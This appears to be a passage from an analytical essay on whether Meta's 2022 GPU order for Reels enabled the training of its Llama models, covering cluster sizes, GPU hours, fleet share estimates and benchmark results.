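The record for Llama 2 is slightly inconsistent. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) says that Meta also used production clusters, which normally serve its products. The paper's power figures may explain the inconsistency. Meta capped each GPU at 400 watts on the research cluster and 350 watts in production, and the only model listed at 350 watts is the 34-billion-parameter model. Meta held that model back because it had not had time to test its safety properly, so every Llama 2 model it released was probably trained on the research cluster.

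Training for Llama 3 moved to production clusters. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, trained on up to 16,384 H100s and took 30.84 million GPU hours, or about 78 days with all those chips running. For Llama 4, the model card in Meta's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) lists H100s in custom-built clusters and production infrastructure.

| Models | Chips | GPU hours | Where they trained |
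|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (February 2023) | 2,048 A100s | 1.77 million | Research SuperCluster |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | A100s | 3.31 million | Research SuperCluster; one model probably in production |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 39.3 million | Production clusters |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | H100s | 7.38 million | Custom clusters and production infrastructure |

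An hour in the first two rows represents less computation than an hour in the last two, because an H100 can do roughly three times as many calculations per second as an A100.

### Which machines the 2022 order could have supplied

The Reels surplus probably had nothing to do with Llama 1. In his memo, Cox treated the Research SuperCluster as a research priority, separate from the GPUs for Reels. The orders worth billions of dollars that Reuters reported may have included chips for both, but researchers would have had their cluster even if Zuckerberg had not doubled the order for Reels.

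The final training runs for Llama 1 and Llama 2 also didn't need much of the cluster's capacity. At its full size of 16,000 GPUs, the cluster could have completed the Llama 1 runs in under five days and the Llama 2 runs in about nine. Meta had already trained OPT-175B, a language model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which it published in 2022. Touvron and colleagues put that run at 34 days on 992 A100s.

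The unreleased Llama 2 model is a better candidate. Training it took 1.04 million GPU hours, apparently on A100s in a production cluster, the kind of hardware Meta was buying for ranking in 2022. According to Meta's engineering history, when the company began training language models, it had to enlarge its training jobs from 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000, a whole ranking cluster, within a few weeks.

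Meta built two H100 clusters in late 2023 and trained the largest Llama 3 model on one of them. Each cluster had 24,576 GPUs, for a total of 49,152 (Meta, 2024). At the $20,000 per chip assumed earlier, the GPUs would have cost about $1 billion, so an order worth several billion dollars could easily have included them. But Meta would have had to order H100s in 2022 for delivery a year later, and nobody outside Meta and Nvidia knows whether it did. Meta could also have ordered them in early 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known.

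The connection to Llama 4 is even weaker. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training a much larger model, Behemoth, on 32,000 GPUs, more than either of the 2023 clusters contained.

### The fleet of 2024

Zuckerberg told Patel that the clusters for training the big models had 22,000 or 24,000 GPUs each. Two clusters of 22,000 would be 12.6% of the 350,000 H100s that Meta aimed to have by the end of 2024, and two of 24,576 would be 14.0%. Either pair would be 7–8% of the 600,000 H100 equivalents planned for the whole fleet.

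The 14% figure expresses clusters from late 2023 as a share of the fleet planned for a year later. It also leaves out the GPUs used to answer users' questions, fine-tune the models and run smaller experiments, so it doesn't show that Meta used only 14% of its H100s for generative AI.

An estimate of the 2023 fleet gives a very different share. The Next Platform combined H100 allocations from the research firm Omdia with Meta's announced target of 350,000 and concluded that the H100s of 2023 and 2024 would fill twenty clusters of 24,576, or about 490,000 chips. Subtracting the 350,000 leaves roughly 140,000 for 2023. The total is probably too high, because it treats all 350,000 as new in 2024, when that was the target for the whole fleet. The Next Platform also admitted to "a lot of guessing". But if 140,000 is about right, the two new clusters contained about 35% of Meta's H100s at the end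 of 2023.

According to Meta's engineering history, the company later emptied five production data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. That cluster equals 37% of the 2024 target.

Even so, training finished language models needed little of the planned capacity. In less than five days, 350,000 H100s provide as many GPU hours as training the whole Llama 3.1 family took. Ranking, inference and experiments could use the rest, and there was still competition for chips in April 2024. Zuckerberg told Patel that the GPUs were "pegged training the 405B". He also said that the 70-billion-parameter model was still improving when Meta stopped training it, and that Meta had to choose between continuing and starting experiments for Llama 4.

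Meta was also still deciding how much to buy in February 2024, when it raised the top of its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $2 billion, making the range $30–37 billion. It attributed the change to its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need for future research and products, and it expected infrastructure spending to keep growing after 2024. This suggests that Meta had not secured its whole 2024 fleet in 2022.

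How much of the fleet, then, might have come from the 2022 order? The $2 billion and $6 billion examples used earlier give a rough idea, at $20,000 per chip and assuming that NVIDIA delivered everything by the end of 2023:

- 100,000 A100s would be about 32,000 H100 equivalents, or 5% of the 600,000.
- 300,000 A100s would be about 95,000, or 16%.
- 300,000 chips that included all of the roughly 140,000 H100s from 2023 would be about 190,000, or 32%.

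The last case is very generous because it credits the 2022 order with every H100 Meta received in 2023 and ignores their higher price. If half the order was surplus, the surplus accounts for half of each percentage. A bigger order or later deliveries would raise these figures, but any plausible 2022 purchase is unlikely to account for most of the 2024 fleet.

### Whether Meta had a lead

Meta bought its way into the top group of GPU owners, but whether it led depends on what one counts.

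Despite its 2022 GPU order, Meta ranks fourth in total AI computing power, with about 11% of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimates. The research group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100 equivalents, around a quarter of the world's total. It puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at roughly 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. Epoch AI calculates that these five companies together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

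Meta ranks higher when counting only chips bought from outside suppliers, which is closer to what the 2022 order was about. Almost 4 million of Google's equivalents are its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google therefore has roughly 0.5 to 1.9 million from other suppliers, fewer than Meta's 2.25 million. Microsoft, which relies mostly on NVIDIA, is still ahead of Meta. Meta has probably bought more GPUs than Google while having far less total computing power, which is why tallies of H100s made its position look stronger than it was.

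These estimates are highly uncertain. Epoch AI starts from NVIDIA's disclosures that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. It raised Meta's recent share after checking the results against each company's capex. The conversion to H100 equivalents uses the chips' maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is a poor guide to memory or networking performance. Epoch AI notes that the count excludes Meta's own chips. Coverage is also weaker before 2023, when the Reels order would have appeared.

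Meta's best claim to a lead is the size of its clusters. Meta calls its two 2023 machines "amongst the largest in the world", and the first publicly known systems with 100,000 H100s appeared only in late 2024. Meta's 129,000-GPU cluster was in that class. By 2025 Meta was working on Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several data-centre buildings, weatherproof tents and rented space nearby. It was also planning Hyperion, which is due to start operating in 2028 and could grow to five gigawatts. Meta would have decided to build machines like these long after it had caught up on Reels.

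None of this measures how much computing power a company's AI lab can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that separately, because Google and Meta do not give their whole fleets to their frontier labs, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. It models each lab's usage many times with different assumptions and reports the median with a 90% range. A lab that owns almost no chips can therefore have more computing power available than one whose parent company owns millions but needs them to rank videos.

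### What Meta built with it

Owning GPUs was not enough to give Meta the best models. In July 2023, Touvron and colleagues reported that Meta's largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B nearly closed that gap with 85.2%, but it came out sixteen months after GPT-4.

By early 2025 Meta also faced competitors with a reputation for getting more out of less hardware. Fortune (2025) described an "industry-wide panic" that January over the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. Zuckerberg said it was probably too early to have a strong opinion about what DeepSeek meant for Meta. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April, it described Maverick, the larger of the two released models, as comparable to DeepSeek's v3 on reasoning and coding, a modest benchmark for a company with one of the world's largest GPU fleets.

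Llama 4 was an improvement in efficiency. On the model card, Meta reports that Maverick scored 85.5% on MMLU, almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B, and 61.2% on a mathematics test, where the older model scored 53.5%. Training Maverick took 2.38 million GPU hours, one-thirteenth as many as the older model. But Maverick learned partly from Behemoth's outputs, and that figure does not include Behemoth's training.

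Behemoth, Meta's most ambitious model, was still training at the launch. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token (a piece of a word). Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, so one pass through the roughly 30 trillion tokens in Meta's data would take about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1.4 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its predecessor, Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed Meta reported, 32,000 GPUs could do that in about seven weeks. Meta's fleet had grown by much more than 1.4 times, so the number of GPUs probably wasn't what held Llama 4 back.

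Meta's presentation of the results was also rather selective. It claimed the best mathematics results for Behemoth only among "non-reasoning models", which excluded systems that work through a problem step by step before answering. Maverick's high score on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, came from an experimental chat version. Later in 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work, and its frontier lab is now called Meta Superintelligence Labs. More GPUs had let Meta's researchers train large models, but the company evidently thought they needed more than hardware.

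### What would have happened without the early order

Meta could have afforded to buy GPUs later. It reported $43.0 billion of free cash flow for 2023 and $65.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of that year. The early order could still have helped by getting Meta chips sooner, forcing it to prepare its data centres or giving its engineers experience running large clusters.

The most obvious benefit of the early order was getting GPUs sooner, though the size of that benefit depends on how much of 2023's supply Meta had ordered in advance. Suppose the 140,000 H100s arrived evenly over the year and all came from early orders, and that waiting for ChatGPT's release before ordering would have delayed every delivery by six months. Meta would then have ended 2023 with 70,000. It could still have built both large clusters, but would have had about 21,000 H100s left for everything else instead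 of 91,000. Meta would have had to choose between slowing Llama 3 and leaving the recommendation and advertising teams short of GPUs. On these assumptions, the early order gave Meta a substantial advantage for about a year.

The redesigned data centres probably mattered less to Llama than one might expect. In February 2024 Meta was still planning to increase construction at sites with the new design. The power available in a single building limited its first H100 clusters. At 700 watts each, 24,576 GPUs need about 17 megawatts for the GPUs alone. Meta cleared out existing buildings for the 129,000-GPU cluster, which it could have done without the 2022 redesign, provided it had the chips and the networking.

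Meta's operating experience is better documented. It trained Llama 2 partly on its research cluster, which used a specialised InfiniBand network, and partly on a production cluster with a cheaper network based on ordinary Ethernet equipment. Touvron and colleagues found that the Ethernet network worked almost as well with up to 2,000 GPUs. Meta then used Ethernet to train Llama 3 405B on eight times as many GPUs. One failed GPU can stop thousands of others, and Meta says that it and its partners cut the rate of interruptions in large training jobs about 50-fold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* still records 148 interruptions to the 405B run from faulty GPUs and another 72 from GPU memory failures.

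Meta would have gained some of that experience from the Research SuperCluster anyway. But its engineers were running thousands of GPUs in production because Meta was trying to fix Reels, and a company that started in 2023 would have had to learn how to do this while also waiting for chips.

Without the early order, Llama 1 and 2 would probably have appeared at about the same time, but Llama 3 might have come months later, or Meta might have made less progress on Reels and advertising. By the end of 2025 the difference in hardware would have been small. The hypothetical orders above equal between 1% and 8% of the 2.25 million H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates for Meta, even if all those chips were still running.
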